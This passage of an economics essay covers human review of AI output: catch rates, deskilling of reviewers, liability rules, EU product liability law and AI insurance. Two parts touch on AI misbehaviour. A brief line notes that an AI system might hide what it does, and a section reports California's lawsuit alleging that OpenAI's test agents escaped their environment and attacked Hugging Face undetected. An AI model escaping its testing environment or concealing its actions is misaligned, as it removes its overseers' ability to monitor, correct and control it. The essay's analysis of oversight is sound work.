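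People usually treat this effect as a reason to worry about cutting oversight, but it also lowers the value of the oversight a firm already buys. Suppose the firm's $5 check catches 80% of errors from the 2% model, and the catch rate falls by an illustrative 20 points for each tenfold improvement in the model.

| Model error rate | Catch rate | Loss prevented per check | Loss prevented if the catch rate stayed at 80% |
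|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 80% | $160 | $160 |
| 0.2% | 60% | $12 | $16 |
| 0.02% | 40% | $0.80 | $1.60 |

If reviewers catch a constant share of errors, checking stops paying for itself when the error rate drops to about 0.063%. That threshold rises to about 0.094% if the share they catch falls as errors become rarer, so a rational firm would stop checking sooner as models improve. This prevalence effect strengthens the economic case for less ordinary review, even though it also makes the remaining errors more likely to get through.

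It also raises the value of changing how people review. *Eliminating the Low-Prevalence Effect in Visual Search With a Remarkably Simple Strategy* reports three experiments with about 40 adults each. The low-prevalence effect shrank greatly when participants had to pick the item most similar to a target every time, instead of saying whether a target was present. A firm could similarly ask reviewers to name the most doubtful figure in every document. The participants weren't checking an AI's work, so a firm would have to test whether the method carries over.

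Sending only doubtful cases to people also makes errors more common among the cases they review. In the study by Jain and colleagues, 39.5% of the sentences sent to people contained an AI error, compared with 12.3% of all sentences. Seeding errors also makes them more common among the cases they are added to. But the Airport Scanner result concerns how often each kind of item appears, which suggests that seeding familiar mistakes may do little to help reviewers find an unfamiliar one.

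Measuring the catch rate for a very accurate model takes many hours of review. To see how people handle 100 genuine errors from the model with a 0.02% error rate, a researcher would need them to review about 500,000 outputs. At 47 seconds each, as in the fact-checking experiment, that would take about 6,500 hours. Planting errors would take less time, but planted errors may be easier to spot.

### Costly and deliberate errors

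Participants in the experiments had little to lose from a mistake. The fact-checkers earned 35 cents for each correct answer and a chance of winning $20, and the recruiters could earn a bonus of up to $20. Higher stakes would probably make people more careful, but careful people can still be overconfident, and overconfidence reduced the fact-checkers' accuracy more than reduced effort did. The Swedish trial is a better guide to serious errors because the radiologists were doing their normal work with real patients. Its results apply most directly to tasks where a person and an AI can judge the same image independently.

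An increase in overall accuracy can be misleading when some errors do much more harm than others. In one set of questions, Shi and colleagues asked people to judge whether detailed plans by AI agents were safe. Without help, people missed about 10% of the unsafe plans. They missed 19% with Sonnet's help and 15% with Gemini's, although both models made them better at recognizing safe plans. If approving an unsafe plan does far more damage than rejecting a safe one, this help is harmful even if it raises the total number of correct answers.

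Some errors are deliberate. Dell'Acqua mentions websites that help job applicants get their résumés past screening software, and an AI system might hide what it is doing. Shi and colleagues found that people working without help could correct a relatively large share of the AI's answers on tasks about deception, which is some reason to keep people involved in those tasks. But Sonnet's help lowered people's accuracy on the questions about lying by 6.2 percentage points, and two of the methods for deciding when to believe a person missed many of the corrections that people could make on the deception tasks.

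None of these people faced an opponent who was learning their habits. Someone who knows that a firm reviews only doubtful cases can look for errors that the AI makes with confidence, and the design that worked best in the fact-checking experiment would miss all of them. Random checks are harder to evade. If reviewers examine 5% of all decisions and catch 40% of the errors they see, they have a 2% chance of catching a single planted error and a 64% chance of catching at least one of 50. Random checks can therefore help against repeated small frauds, but they offer little protection against a single error that does all the damage at once.

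## Whether oversight can be restored after it has been cut

Letting reviewers go is risky mainly because a firm cannot bring them back the moment a model gets worse. It has to find and train people, and any reviewers it kept may be out of practice.

In the running example, the firm has no reviewers once it uses the model with a 0.02% error rate. If that rate rises to 0.2%, each decision costs about $13.40 more than it would with the right amount of review. At 10,000 decisions a week, the firm loses $1.6 million if it needs 12 weeks to rebuild its review team. If the model fails this way once every four years on average, keeping a team ready is worth up to 77 cents per decision. If the firm could rebuild in one week, a ready team would be worth only up to 6 cents per decision. Both figures assume that the firm notices the failure immediately and can't switch the system off while it trains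 people.

### How a better checker reduces human skill

Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, model an organization whose staff look for errors with the help of an automated checker that sometimes stops working. People and checker both supply evidence about whether an output is wrong, and the evidence adds up:

Detection rate = Φ(√(baseline + skill + checker) − 1.645)

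The baseline is the evidence people have without special training, set at 0.25 in the illustration. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. Subtracting 1.645 limits false alarms to 5% of correct outputs. When the checker fails, its term drops to zero.

Suppose reviewers have a skill of 2.46. With a weak checker, worth 2.25, one more unit of skill raises detection from 72% to 79%. With a strong checker, worth 16, it raises detection only from 99.6% to 99.7%. That unit still adds 11 percentage points during a failure, but failures are less common than normal operation, so the organization buys less skill when the checker improves.

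In the illustration, the checker is unavailable 20% of the time, and skill declines by 15% per period unless practice or training replaces what is lost. Practice is expensive because people do work that the machine could do faster. The organization bears all the harm from errors and minimizes the sum of that harm and the cost of maintaining skill.

| Checker | Routine work kept for practice | Detection while checker works | When it first fails | After 5 periods | After 10 periods |
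|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least informative | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.1% | 77.8% |
| Intermediate | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 69.7% | 74.6% |
| Most informative | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 62.6% | 71.5% |

These results are simulated from assumed parameters. Each failure follows a long period without one. Over the long run, the organization with the best checker misses 8.8% of errors, compared with 15.0% for the organization with the weakest checker, so it isn't being careless. During failures, however, it misses 41.3%, compared with 23.0% for the organization with the weakest checker.

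How long failures last matters as well as how often they occur. If the checker is out 20% of the time but each period's failure is independent of the last, a first unit of skill is worth the same whether or not the checker is working. If failures tend to last, that unit is worth more than twice as much during a failure as before one, so the organization has a reason to put off much of its training until the checker has failed.

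Skill and the checker can be complements, but only if the organization tolerates false alarms on less than about 2.3% of correct outputs and detects fewer than half of the errors. Under such a strict limit, weak evidence rarely justifies an alarm, and more evidence from one source can make further evidence from the other more useful. With a 1% limit, skill and the checker are complements only when the organization detects between about 4% and 29% of errors. Even under a strict limit, a better checker lowers investment in skill if the checker and untrained people together already detect at least half of the errors. As with long chains of AI steps, complementarity appears mainly where performance is poor. The formula assumes that evidence from the two sources simply adds together, which would be wrong for a tool whose output only an expert can interpret.

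### How long training takes

The organizations in the table recover quickly because new training takes effect in the next period. Gan and Gan also consider longer delays. Suppose the organization needs a skill level of at least 1 during a failure, skill shrinks by 10% per period, and training that starts when the checker fails takes four periods to have any effect. Reviewers who start at 1 fall to 0.90, 0.81 and 0.729 before the training takes effect. To stay at 1 or above throughout, the organization has to start with 1/0.9³, or about 1.372. With a delay of eight periods, the organization would have to start with about 2.09.

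The same arithmetic applies to staff who leave. Suppose a firm needs ten trained reviewers during a failure, loses 10% of them each month and takes four months to train replacements. It should have 14 when the failure begins. It needs fewer if some trainees are already partway through training, or if reviewers regain skill by checking outputs during the failure.

Maintaining a minimum level of skill can be fairly cheap. In the illustration, keeping the ability to detect at least 50% of errors at all times adds nothing to costs with the two weaker checkers and about 15% with the strongest. Aviation and nuclear regulators already require recent practice for similar reasons.

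An organization without such a reserve can still catch more errors by accepting more false alarms. If the organization with the best checker allows false alarms on 20% of correct outputs instead of 5%, it detects 50.6% of errors at the start of a failure instead of 21.5%. At 10,000 decisions a week, the higher false-alarm rate would hold up about 2,000 correct decisions instead of 500.

### Workers who can leave

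Gan and Gan's result holds only if human skill is useful while the checker works. *Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) studies workers who are worse at a task than the AI, so involving them lowers output whenever the AI works. A firm may involve them anyway, because practice maintains the skill the firm needs when the AI fails. The model separates the AI's capability (how good its output is when it works) from its reliability (how often it works).

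Workers lose skill when they leave the task to a working AI and gain skill when they stay involved. They learn most from an AI that works often enough to learn from but fails often enough to give them practice. The share of the work that has to go through a worker to keep skill constant is

Involvement needed = γ / (γ + φπ)

where γ is the rate of skill loss, φ is the rate of learning and π is the chance that the AI fails. With the rates from one of their examples (γ = 0.3 and φ = 0.5), workers need to be involved in 57% of the work if the AI fails 45% of the time, and in 92% if it fails 5% of the time. Greater reliability therefore makes skill harder to maintain as well as less often necessary.

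| Change | Investment in skill if workers can't leave | Investment in skill if workers can leave |
|---|---|---|
| AI becomes more capable | No change | Rises |
| AI becomes more reliable | Falls | Can rise or fall |
| Worker starts with more skill | Falls | Often rises |

If workers can't leave, their skill affects future output only when the AI fails, so the quality of the AI's output at other times doesn't matter. The firm invests most in the least skilled workers, because they have the most to learn and their wages rise least as they improve.

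The last column describes the model's final period, when firms invest in skill only to attract workers. Firms pay the same standard wages, so workers prefer the job that teaches them more. A more capable AI gives workers more to learn, which makes training a better way to attract them. A more reliable AI can give workers less practice, but it also raises the profit firms make on each worker, so investment can be highest at intermediate reliability.

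Workers who leave also take their skill to a rival. When workers care little about what a job teaches them, firms usually invest less in training than they would if nobody could leave, and never more. In one example with two identical firms, one trains its workers fully and the other doesn't train them at all. The second earns slightly more because it benefits from skill that the first paid for. Cutting oversight can therefore look safe to a single firm, because it expects to hire people whom others have trained.

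The two models give different predictions for an AI that does better work but fails as often as before. Gan and Gan predict that the organization will keep less skill, whereas Singh and colleagues predict no change if workers can't leave. Gan and Gan's assumption fits reviewers who examine outputs every day, while Singh and colleagues' assumption fits a standby team that takes over only when the system stops.

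### Evidence from colonoscopy

The most direct evidence of lost skill comes from medicine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centers that introduced AI in late 2021 to point out possible growths during colonoscopies. Doctors used the AI on some dates and worked without it on others. The researchers compared 795 examinations from the three months before the AI arrived with 648 unassisted examinations from the three months after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

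The share of unassisted examinations in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The drop (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points) remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed.

Nobody knows how many adenomas the doctors missed, so this measure isn't a catch rate, and a change in the patients could produce the same drop. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening program on January 1, 2022, which let the centers take more people from their waiting lists. Total examinations, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. The reason for the examination was unknown for more than a third of the patients in the comparison, which limits how well any adjustment for differences between patients can work.

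In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), the clinical AI professor Venet Osmani suggests that the heavier workload may have tired the doctors or left them less time. Osmani also doubts that doctors who averaged more than 27 years' experience could lose real skill in three months, and thinks they may have changed their habits instead. The difference matters for restoring oversight, because a doctor who has become used to waiting for the AI's prompt may recover soon after the AI is removed, while one who has lost the ability to spot adenomas needs retraining.

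Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, tested what happens after doctors stop using AI. Their Norwegian trial followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of AI use, and measured how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimeters.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
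|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's polyp detection rate after AI was removed differed significantly from its rate before AI was introduced. For the experienced doctors, the result is consistent with anything from a 24% fall to a 12% rise in the odds of finding a polyp. The Polish estimate for adenomas was a 31% fall. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may disappear once doctors stop using AI entirely, since the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. Ordinary learning during the trial could have hidden some loss of skill, especially among the less experienced doctors.

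*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), a three-year study at one Japanese center, also found no decline in examinations without AI. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025), trainees who had learned with AI later did better on quality measures, though the study covered only six doctors. Budzyń and colleagues described their Polish study as hypothesis-generating when they responded to letters about it, including *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues, 2025).

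These studies support a temporary lapse more than a lasting loss. But all these doctors kept doing colonoscopies, whereas a firm that drops review gives its former reviewers no practice. Gan and Gan cite a study of 126 airline pilots that may be a closer comparison. In that study, recent flying predicted performance on a manual approach better than total flying experience did.

### When losing some skill is worth it

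A firm that foresees all this may still be right to accept some loss of skill. Singh and colleagues describe a model by Caosun and Aral in which a decision-maker who looks ahead still adopts AI and ends up with less skill. In Gan and Gan's illustration, a better checker lowers total cost even when that total includes every error the organization will miss during failures.

The American Gastroenterological Association's *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds* describes a study of more than 334,000 colonoscopies at US veterans' hospitals, where adenoma detection rose by 4 percentage points at sites that adopted AI. If AI is nearly always available, a gain like that could outweigh worse results on the rare days without it. Results at the Polish centers were less encouraging, because doctors there found adenomas in 25.3% of colonoscopies with the AI on, no better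 than before they had it.

Van de Sande and colleagues argue that doctors can safely shift their attention to other tasks as long as hospitals preserve the skills doctors need when AI is unavailable or wrong. They recommend regular practice with the AI switched off. A firm needs less of this practice if it can stop its system safely or has an independent second checker.

Accepting the loss becomes a mistake if errors cluster when the checker is down. A software change might disable the checker and introduce errors at the same time, or an attacker might wait for the checker to fail. Gan and Gan's figures imply that the best checker leaves more errors uncaught overall than the weakest one if errors are more than about 2.7 times as common during failures as at other times and the organization hasn't planned for this.

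The choice can also benefit the firm while harming everyone else. With the intermediate checker, an organization that bears only 30% of the harm keeps less than a quarter as much skill as one that bears all of it. When the checker first fails, the former detects 23% of errors and the latter 50%.

Rehiring reviewers may fail just when a firm needs them. If many firms use the same model, a faulty update could send them all looking for reviewers at once, and those that relied on other firms to train people would compete for the same few candidates.

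## How liability and insurance change what a firm spends on oversight

A firm chooses its oversight by looking at the losses it expects to pay for, which may be smaller than the losses it causes. A customer may never notice a wrong decision, may find it too small to sue over, or may have signed a contract that limits the firm's liability. If the firm bears only a share b of each loss, another dollar of review is worth paying for until

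b · p · q′(e) · L = 1

In the running example, this gives e = 2 · ln(bpL/2).

| Share of the loss the firm bears | Best review spending, 2% model | Best review spending, 0.2% model | Residual error rate with either model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $9.21 | $4.61 | 0.02% |
| 50% | $7.82 | $3.22 | 0.04% |
| 10% | $4.61 | $0 | 0.2% |

With the 0.2% model, a firm that bears a tenth of the loss spends nothing on review and lets through ten times as many errors as a firm that bears all of it. The firm pays $2 per decision and other people lose $18. Review would have cut the combined cost from $20 to $6.61.

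When the firm in the last row replaces the 2% model with the 0.2% model, it saves $4.61 per decision, but the public suffers the same harm as before. The public gains only from improvements beyond 0.2%.

In principle, courts could raise damages to account for victims who never win compensation. If only one victim in ten wins, awarding that victim ten times the loss would make the firm's expected payments equal the harm it causes. But a court would have to know how many victims never sue.

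### Strict liability and negligence

Under strict liability, a firm pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. Under negligence, it pays only if it took less care than a court considers reasonable. Under a test the American judge Learned Hand set out in 1947, a precaution is reasonable if it costs less than the harm it prevents multiplied by the chance of that harm. Applied to each extra dollar of review, the test gives the same spending level as the calculation for a firm that bears its own losses. With the 0.2% model, that level is $4.61 per decision.

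A firm that spends $4.61 on review meets the court's standard and owes nothing, so victims bear the remaining $2 of expected loss. If it spends less, it owes damages for every uncaught error and its total cost rises above $6.61, so it chooses to meet the standard. Cutting review is legally safe only if the standard falls as models improve, as it would under Hand's test, where the reasonable amount to spend with the 0.02% model is zero.

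Negligence works better than strict liability when a firm expects to pay only part of the damages. Under strict liability, a firm that expects to pay 40% spends $2.77 on review. Under negligence, the same firm spends the $4.61 that the standard requires, because falling short would cost it $4.77 in review and damages. A firm meets the standard as long as it expects to pay at least 37% of the loss. A firm that expects to pay only a tenth ignores the standard, because doing so costs it $2 instead of $4.61.

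Courts can also set the standard of care too high or too low. If a court still expects the $9.21 of review that suited the 2% model, the firm with the 0.2% model does better to spend $4.61 and pay damages, just as it would under strict liability. A standard that is too low does more harm. If every firm in an industry has stopped checking and the court treats common practice as reasonable, no firm has to pay for its errors. Hand rejected that reasoning in a 1932 case about tugboats without radios, because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a precaution.

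A negligence rule also encourages firms to automate too much. Each automated decision costs the firm $4.61, but the total cost, including the victims' losses, is $6.61. The firm will therefore automate a decision that is worth only $5 to it. Strict liability would prevent this by making the firm pay for the victims' losses.

A court judging negligence has to assess how much care a firm took, and it can check payrolls and activity logs more easily than reviewers' attention. If the standard is based on spending, a firm can meet it by hiring reviewers who barely read the work they check. Under strict liability, the firm is liable for harm however much care it took, so it has a reason to make sure its reviewers catch errors. This makes it worth paying for methods such as planting known errors to test whether reviewers find them.

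### Firms that cannot pay

A firm can't lose more than it owns, so it has too little reason to prevent harm that exceeds its assets. The economist Steven Shavell described this "judgment-proof problem" in 1986.

In the earlier example where one error in 10,000 costs $1 billion, a firm that used the 0.02% model and could pay for every loss in full would spend $4.80 per decision on review. If the firm owns only $10 million, a disaster costs it only that much, so its average loss per error falls from about $110,000 to $11,000. It then spends 19 cents per decision, and ten times as many errors get through. A negligence rule would not help here, because the firm would rather risk bankruptcy than spend $4.80 on review.

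Real firms may be more careful than this, since managers would lose their jobs and owners would lose future profits as well as current assets. But a small company that deploys a powerful system can easily cause more harm than it could pay for.

One remedy is to make someone else responsible for the shortfall. *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2025) cites work by Hay and Spier, who found that it may be worth making a manufacturer pay whatever its customers can't. An AI developer in that position would have a reason to refuse customers who check too little, if it can identify them. Legislators can also require insurance or prescribe oversight in advance.

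### Who should pay, the developer or the operator

De Chiara and colleagues examine whether an AI system's developer or its operator (the person or organization using it) should pay when a false output harms someone else. In their model, an expert such as a doctor or an engineer chooses between a safe option and a risky one that pays more but may injure a third party. An AI system recommends one of the two. The recommendation is right when the system's information is sound, but only half the time when it is hallucinating. The expert can pay for a check that exposes some hallucinations. The developer can invest in accuracy, but buyers can't see how much it invests.

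If the model's accuracy were fixed, it would be best to hold the expert who operates it liable for harm. The expert would then weigh the cost of a check against all the harm it might prevent. If the developer pays instead, the expert has only a reputation to protect, and experts with little reputation at stake follow every favorable recommendation without checking it.

When the developer is liable, experts with a lot of reputation at stake can take too much risk or too little. With a weak AI system, they may check its advice and then take a risk that isn't worth taking, because the developer will pay for whatever the check misses. In other cases, they know they won't bother to check, so they avoid the AI and choose the safe option, even though using the AI with a check would have been better.

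Operator liability has a different flaw. The developer stops investing in accuracy because it owes no damages and buyers won't pay more for an improvement they can't see. De Chiara and colleagues therefore find that operator liability can be the better rule only if it gets experts to check. The values in one of their illustrations can be used to compare the two rules. Each profit below is the combined profit of the expert and the developer after they compensate victims, in arbitrary units, so it also measures the benefit to society.

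| Share of AI recommendations that are right before the developer invests | Profit if the operator is liable | Does a liable operator check? | Profit if the developer is liable | Share right after the developer invests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 1.12 | Yes | 0.99 | 82% |
| 90% | 2.04 | Yes | 2.19 | 95% |
| 95% | 2.36 | No | 2.60 | 99% |

When the developer is liable, experts in this illustration never check. At a model quality of 75%, their checks would be worth more than the developer's investment, so the operator should be liable. Between about 83% and 95%, experts would still check if they were liable, but society gains more from the developer's investment, so the developer should be liable. Above 95%, experts wouldn't check under either rule, so operator liability achieves nothing. The argument for making developers pay gets stronger as models improve.

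This conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that buyers can't see accuracy. If they could, the developer could charge for it, and operator liability would produce both the right accuracy and the right amount of checking. Real developers publish test results and compete for customers who run their own tests, so they have some reason to invest in accuracy even without liability. Reliable public error rates would strengthen the case for making operators liable.

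### When a better model stops useful checking

De Chiara and colleagues also show that better technology can leave the expert and the developer worse off together. This can happen when the developer is liable and experts check only to protect their reputations. Once the AI is accurate enough, the risk to their reputations is too small to justify checking, but the AI's errors still cost the developer a lot in damages. The developer would like the experts to keep checking but can't make them do so.

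In the running example, a $5 check catches 90% of errors. Suppose each uncaught error costs $10,000, of which the operator loses $4,000 in reputation and the developer pays $6,000 in compensation. If the model errs on 0.2% of decisions, the check saves the operator $7.20 per decision, so the operator checks, and the total cost per decision is $7 ($5 for the check and $2 in losses). If the error rate falls to 0.1%, the check saves the operator only $3.60, so the operator stops checking and the total cost rises to $10. An operator who bore the whole loss would have kept checking, at a total cost of $6.

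Better checking can also make the model worse. If experts catch more hallucinations, the developer owes less in damages and has less reason to invest in accuracy. The developer may cut its investment too far because it ignores what accuracy is worth to the expert. Model quality and oversight are therefore substitutes for the developer as well as for the operator.

A stronger concern for reputation can have the same effect. Cautious experts won't follow the AI unless it is very accurate. If the damages the developer would owe are too small to make it aim for that accuracy, experts expect a worse system and don't use it, and the developer invests nothing.

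One compromise makes the operator liable unless it checked, in which case the developer pays. De Chiara and colleagues find that this leads to more checking than either simple rule, and sometimes to too much. Suppose a model with a 0.1% error rate creates an expected loss of $10, and a $5 check catches only 40% of errors. The check prevents $4 of loss, so it isn't worth doing, but the operator will pay for it anyway to avoid $10 of expected liability. The rule also requires courts to establish whether a check took place, and sometimes what it found.

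The developer and the operator can instead share the loss. Each takes more care as its share grows, the operator by checking better and the developer by building a better model. When the risky option would be worth taking even without the AI's advice, experts follow a favorable recommendation without checking it, no matter who is liable. De Chiara and colleagues would therefore make the developer pay in that case.

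Buiten (2022) observes that partly autonomous AI systems shift control from users to producers, which favors developer liability. Li, Faure and Havu (2022), in *Liability Rules for AI-Related Harm*, stress that AI systems aren't yet fully autonomous, so the law has to give the people around them good incentives.

### Product liability in Europe

European Union law will soon put more of the cost of AI harm on developers. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually called the revised Product Liability Directive, covers products put on the market or into service after December 8, 2026. It counts software as a product, and people harmed by a defective AI system won't have to prove that its manufacturer was careless.

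Claimants will still have to prove that the system was defective, although courts must presume a defect in some cases, for instance if the manufacturer withholds relevant evidence. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires. A system that makes one mistake in 5,000 decisions may be safe enough to meet both standards, so its developer won't necessarily pay for every error. This liability is therefore narrower than the strict liability in the formula.

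The directive gives developers more reason to improve their models but does little to make operators check the models' output. If a hospital misses a dangerous error by a defective AI system, the developer still owes the patient full compensation. The developer may be able to recover some of the money from the hospital under national law, and the patient may be able to sue the hospital for negligence.

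An operator also counts as a manufacturer if it develops a system for its own use, sells one under its own name, or substantially modifies someone else's and then puts it into service. It then bears the loss whether the cause is a poor model or poor checking, so it has a reason to find the cheapest combination of model quality and checking.

For many business uses, the type of harm matters more than who is liable. The directive covers death, injury, medically recognized psychological harm, damage to property that isn't used exclusively for work, and loss of data that isn't used professionally. It doesn't cover purely financial losses, such as an insurance payout that an AI system wrongly refuses. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) notes that JPMorgan leaves customers to bear the losses its AI agent causes, and that the directive won't make companies pay for purely financial losses. Manufacturers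 can't use a contract to escape liability for harm the directive does cover.

EU member states have to put these rules into national law, and many are late. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's survey from less than four months before the deadline, found that three of the 27 states had finished and 12 had prepared draft laws. Five days before the deadline, Austria's government had still not sent a bill to parliament, according to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026).

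A second EU proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have put more pressure on operators by making it easier for victims to bring fault-based claims, including against companies that use AI. The European Commission proposed it in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in October 2026, Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules, while a leading center-right member argued that existing law was enough.

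The European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability* (2025), a study for its legal affairs committee, recommends strict liability for high-risk systems, with a single operator responsible for each, so victims would know whom to sue. In the United States, senators from both parties want to make developers and users of advanced AI liable for its misuse, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*.

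### California's suit against OpenAI

On November 16, 2026, California sued OpenAI over a cyberattack in which its AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI was testing the agents itself, so it was both developer and operator. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the company knowingly developed dangerous models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, and that it missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped from the test environment. OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control of the agents only after Hugging Face told it about the attack.

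California's argument against OpenAI resembles a negligence claim, since it holds that the Hugging Face attack was foreseeable and that proper oversight would have prevented it. But the state is suing under its unfair competition and public nuisance laws. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports OpenAI's response that the suit appears to single it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified, and that it has since strengthened its safeguards. No court has ruled on the allegations.

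The size of the penalty will determine how much the case changes incentives. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the state is seeking $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, and that the complaint cites more than 80 incidents in which OpenAI lost control of agents during testing. If a court counted one violation per defendant for each of 80 incidents, the penalty would total $400,000, which is unlikely to affect how a large AI company staffs its monitoring. It could also count violations in other ways and reach a much larger sum.

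California also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the alleged practices and wants a court to order changes. Either remedy could matter far more than the fines. Giving up profits could cost the company a lot even if victims lost little, so it could encourage oversight where ordinary damages would not. A court order could directly require better monitoring, whatever the company's financial incentives.

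### Lawyers who cite invented cases

Courts have punished lawyers for citing cases that an AI system invented, which provides an informal test of operator liability. If liability keeps operators checking AI output anywhere, it should do so here, because the lawyer is responsible for the filing and can look up a case quickly and reliably.

De Chiara and colleagues mention the best-known example, in which the New York lawyer Steven Schwartz cited six cases that ChatGPT had made up. In June 2023, a judge imposed a $5,000 penalty on Schwartz, a colleague and their firm. The practice continued despite the publicity. By the end of 2025, Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher who keeps a public database of court decisions about AI-invented material, had recorded more than 500 such decisions.

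That count shows that liability doesn't prevent every lapse, but not whether lawyers check less than they used to. Far more people were using AI by then, judges and opposing lawyers had learned to look for invented cases, and many of the filings came from people representing themselves. Measuring the trend would require knowing what share of AI-assisted filings contained an invented case.

Schwartz told the court that he hadn't known ChatGPT could invent cases. A penalty encourages users to check output only to the extent that they expect errors, so a warning could do more than a larger fine to make lawyers like Schwartz check.

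As models improve, a fixed penalty gives lawyers who know the risk less reason to check citations. Suppose checking a citation costs $5 of a lawyer's time, the model invents one citation in 500, and the court notices half of the invented ones. With a $5,000 penalty, the expected fine for each unchecked citation is $5, just enough to make checking worthwhile. If a better model invents one citation in 5,000, the expected fine drops to 50 cents, and the court would have to raise the penalty to $50,000 to have the same effect. Damage to a lawyer's reputation may matter more than the fine, but it also becomes less likely as models improve.

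### Insurance and prevention

Insurance can undo the incentives that liability creates, because the insurer pays for the errors. Economists call this moral hazard. But Isaac Ehrlich and Gary Becker showed in 1972 that insurance can also encourage prevention.

A firm can spend money to make a loss less likely, such as by checking a payment before it goes out, or to make the loss smaller, such as by recovering the money afterward. Insurance tends to replace spending that makes losses smaller, because both help only when something goes wrong. But insurance can complement spending that makes losses less likely, provided that the premium falls when the firm takes more care.

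The running example shows both effects with the 0.2% model. The firm bears all its losses unless it has insurance.

| Insurance | Review spending per decision | Residual error rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | $4.61 | 0.02% |
| Full cover, premium ignores review | $0 | 0.2% |
| Firm pays the first $1,000 of each loss, premium ignores review | $0 | 0.2% |
| Firm pays the first $5,000 of each loss, premium ignores review | $3.22 | 0.04% |
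| Full cover, premium equals expected claims | $4.61 | 0.02% |
| Full cover, premium is 25% above expected claims | $5.05 | 0.016% |

If the premium doesn't depend on whether the firm reviews decisions, a fully insured firm stops checking. The insurer will expect this and charge at least $20 per decision, so the firm pays at least three times the $6.61 it would cost to check properly and bear the remaining losses. A deductible, the part of each loss that the buyer pays, helps only if it is large. With a $1,000 deductible, the firm bears only a tenth of a $10,000 loss, which isn't enough to justify any review.

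In the last two rows, the insurer can see how much the firm spends on review and sets the premium accordingly. Review then saves the firm money on its premium instead of on its losses. If insurers add 25% to expected claims to cover their own costs, each prevented error saves the firm $12,500, so the firm checks slightly more than it would without insurance. Firms that worry about large losses will pay the extra 25%, whereas a risk-neutral firm would go uninsured.

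Like courts, insurers can see how much a firm spends on oversight more easily than how carefully its reviewers work. Instead of relying on spending, they could base premiums on how many errors planted as a test the reviewers catch. But if reviewers catch 90 out of 100, their true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 83% to 95%. Expected claims would then range from about $3.50 per decision at the lower rate to $1.10 at the higher one, so an insurer would need a larger test to set a fair premium.

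Insurers can also learn from past claims. If the firm makes 10,000 decisions a year with the 0.2% model, the insurer should expect about two claims with full review and 20 without. One year of claims is usually enough to tell the two cases apart, as long as victims notice and report the errors.

Insurance could also help when firms can't pay for the harm they cause, but those firms have little reason to buy it. Without review, the $1 billion disasters in the earlier example add $20 to the expected loss per decision. A firm with $10 million in assets bears only 20 cents of that, because it would go bankrupt before paying the rest. It won't pay a $20 premium for coverage that mostly protects other people unless the law or its customers require it.

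### What insurers offer for AI

Many insurers have responded to AI by limiting what they cover. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses, available from January 2026, that exclude harm caused by generative AI from general liability coverage. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a broader exclusion in 2025 for claims arising from any use of AI.

These exclusions depend on whether AI was involved in the harm, so a firm can't avoid them by checking more carefully. They can still increase oversight, because a firm that loses its cover has to pay for its own errors again. In the running example, a fully insured firm that ignored review would go back to spending $4.61 per decision. The same exclusion barely changes the behavior of a firm with few assets, and it leaves that firm's victims with nobody to pay them.

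Firms may not know which of their insurance policies still apply. Reed Smith advises companies to compare their product liability, cyber and technology policies with the revised Product Liability Directive, and to check the exclusions and which policy covers which loss. A firm that wrongly believes it is covered will spend too little on oversight, and may discover the mistake only after a large claim.

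Some developers offer customers legal protection of their own. De Chiara and colleagues point to Microsoft, which promises to defend paying customers against copyright claims over material its AI software generated. They suggest such a promise can attract customers and commit the developer to preventing infringement. It also gives customers less reason to check for copied material. Other developers warn users to verify the output, which may shift some of the liability back to users.

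New kinds of insurance cover the quality of the model. In 2025, the Canadian company Armilla began offering policies, underwritten at Lloyd's of London, that pay for losses if an AI system performs worse than it did when Armilla assessed it. The Financial Times gave the example of a chatbot whose share of correct answers drops from 95% to 85%. The assessment can help firms that make too few decisions to measure a low error rate on their own.

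This kind of policy covers the sudden failures that make trained reviewers worth keeping available. In the running example, an uninsured firm that needs 12 weeks to rebuild its review team would pay up to 77 cents per decision to keep one ready. A firm whose policy covers all the losses from such a failure would pay nothing for a standby team, unless the insurer required one or charged less to firms that had one.

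## Rules that set a minimum of human oversight

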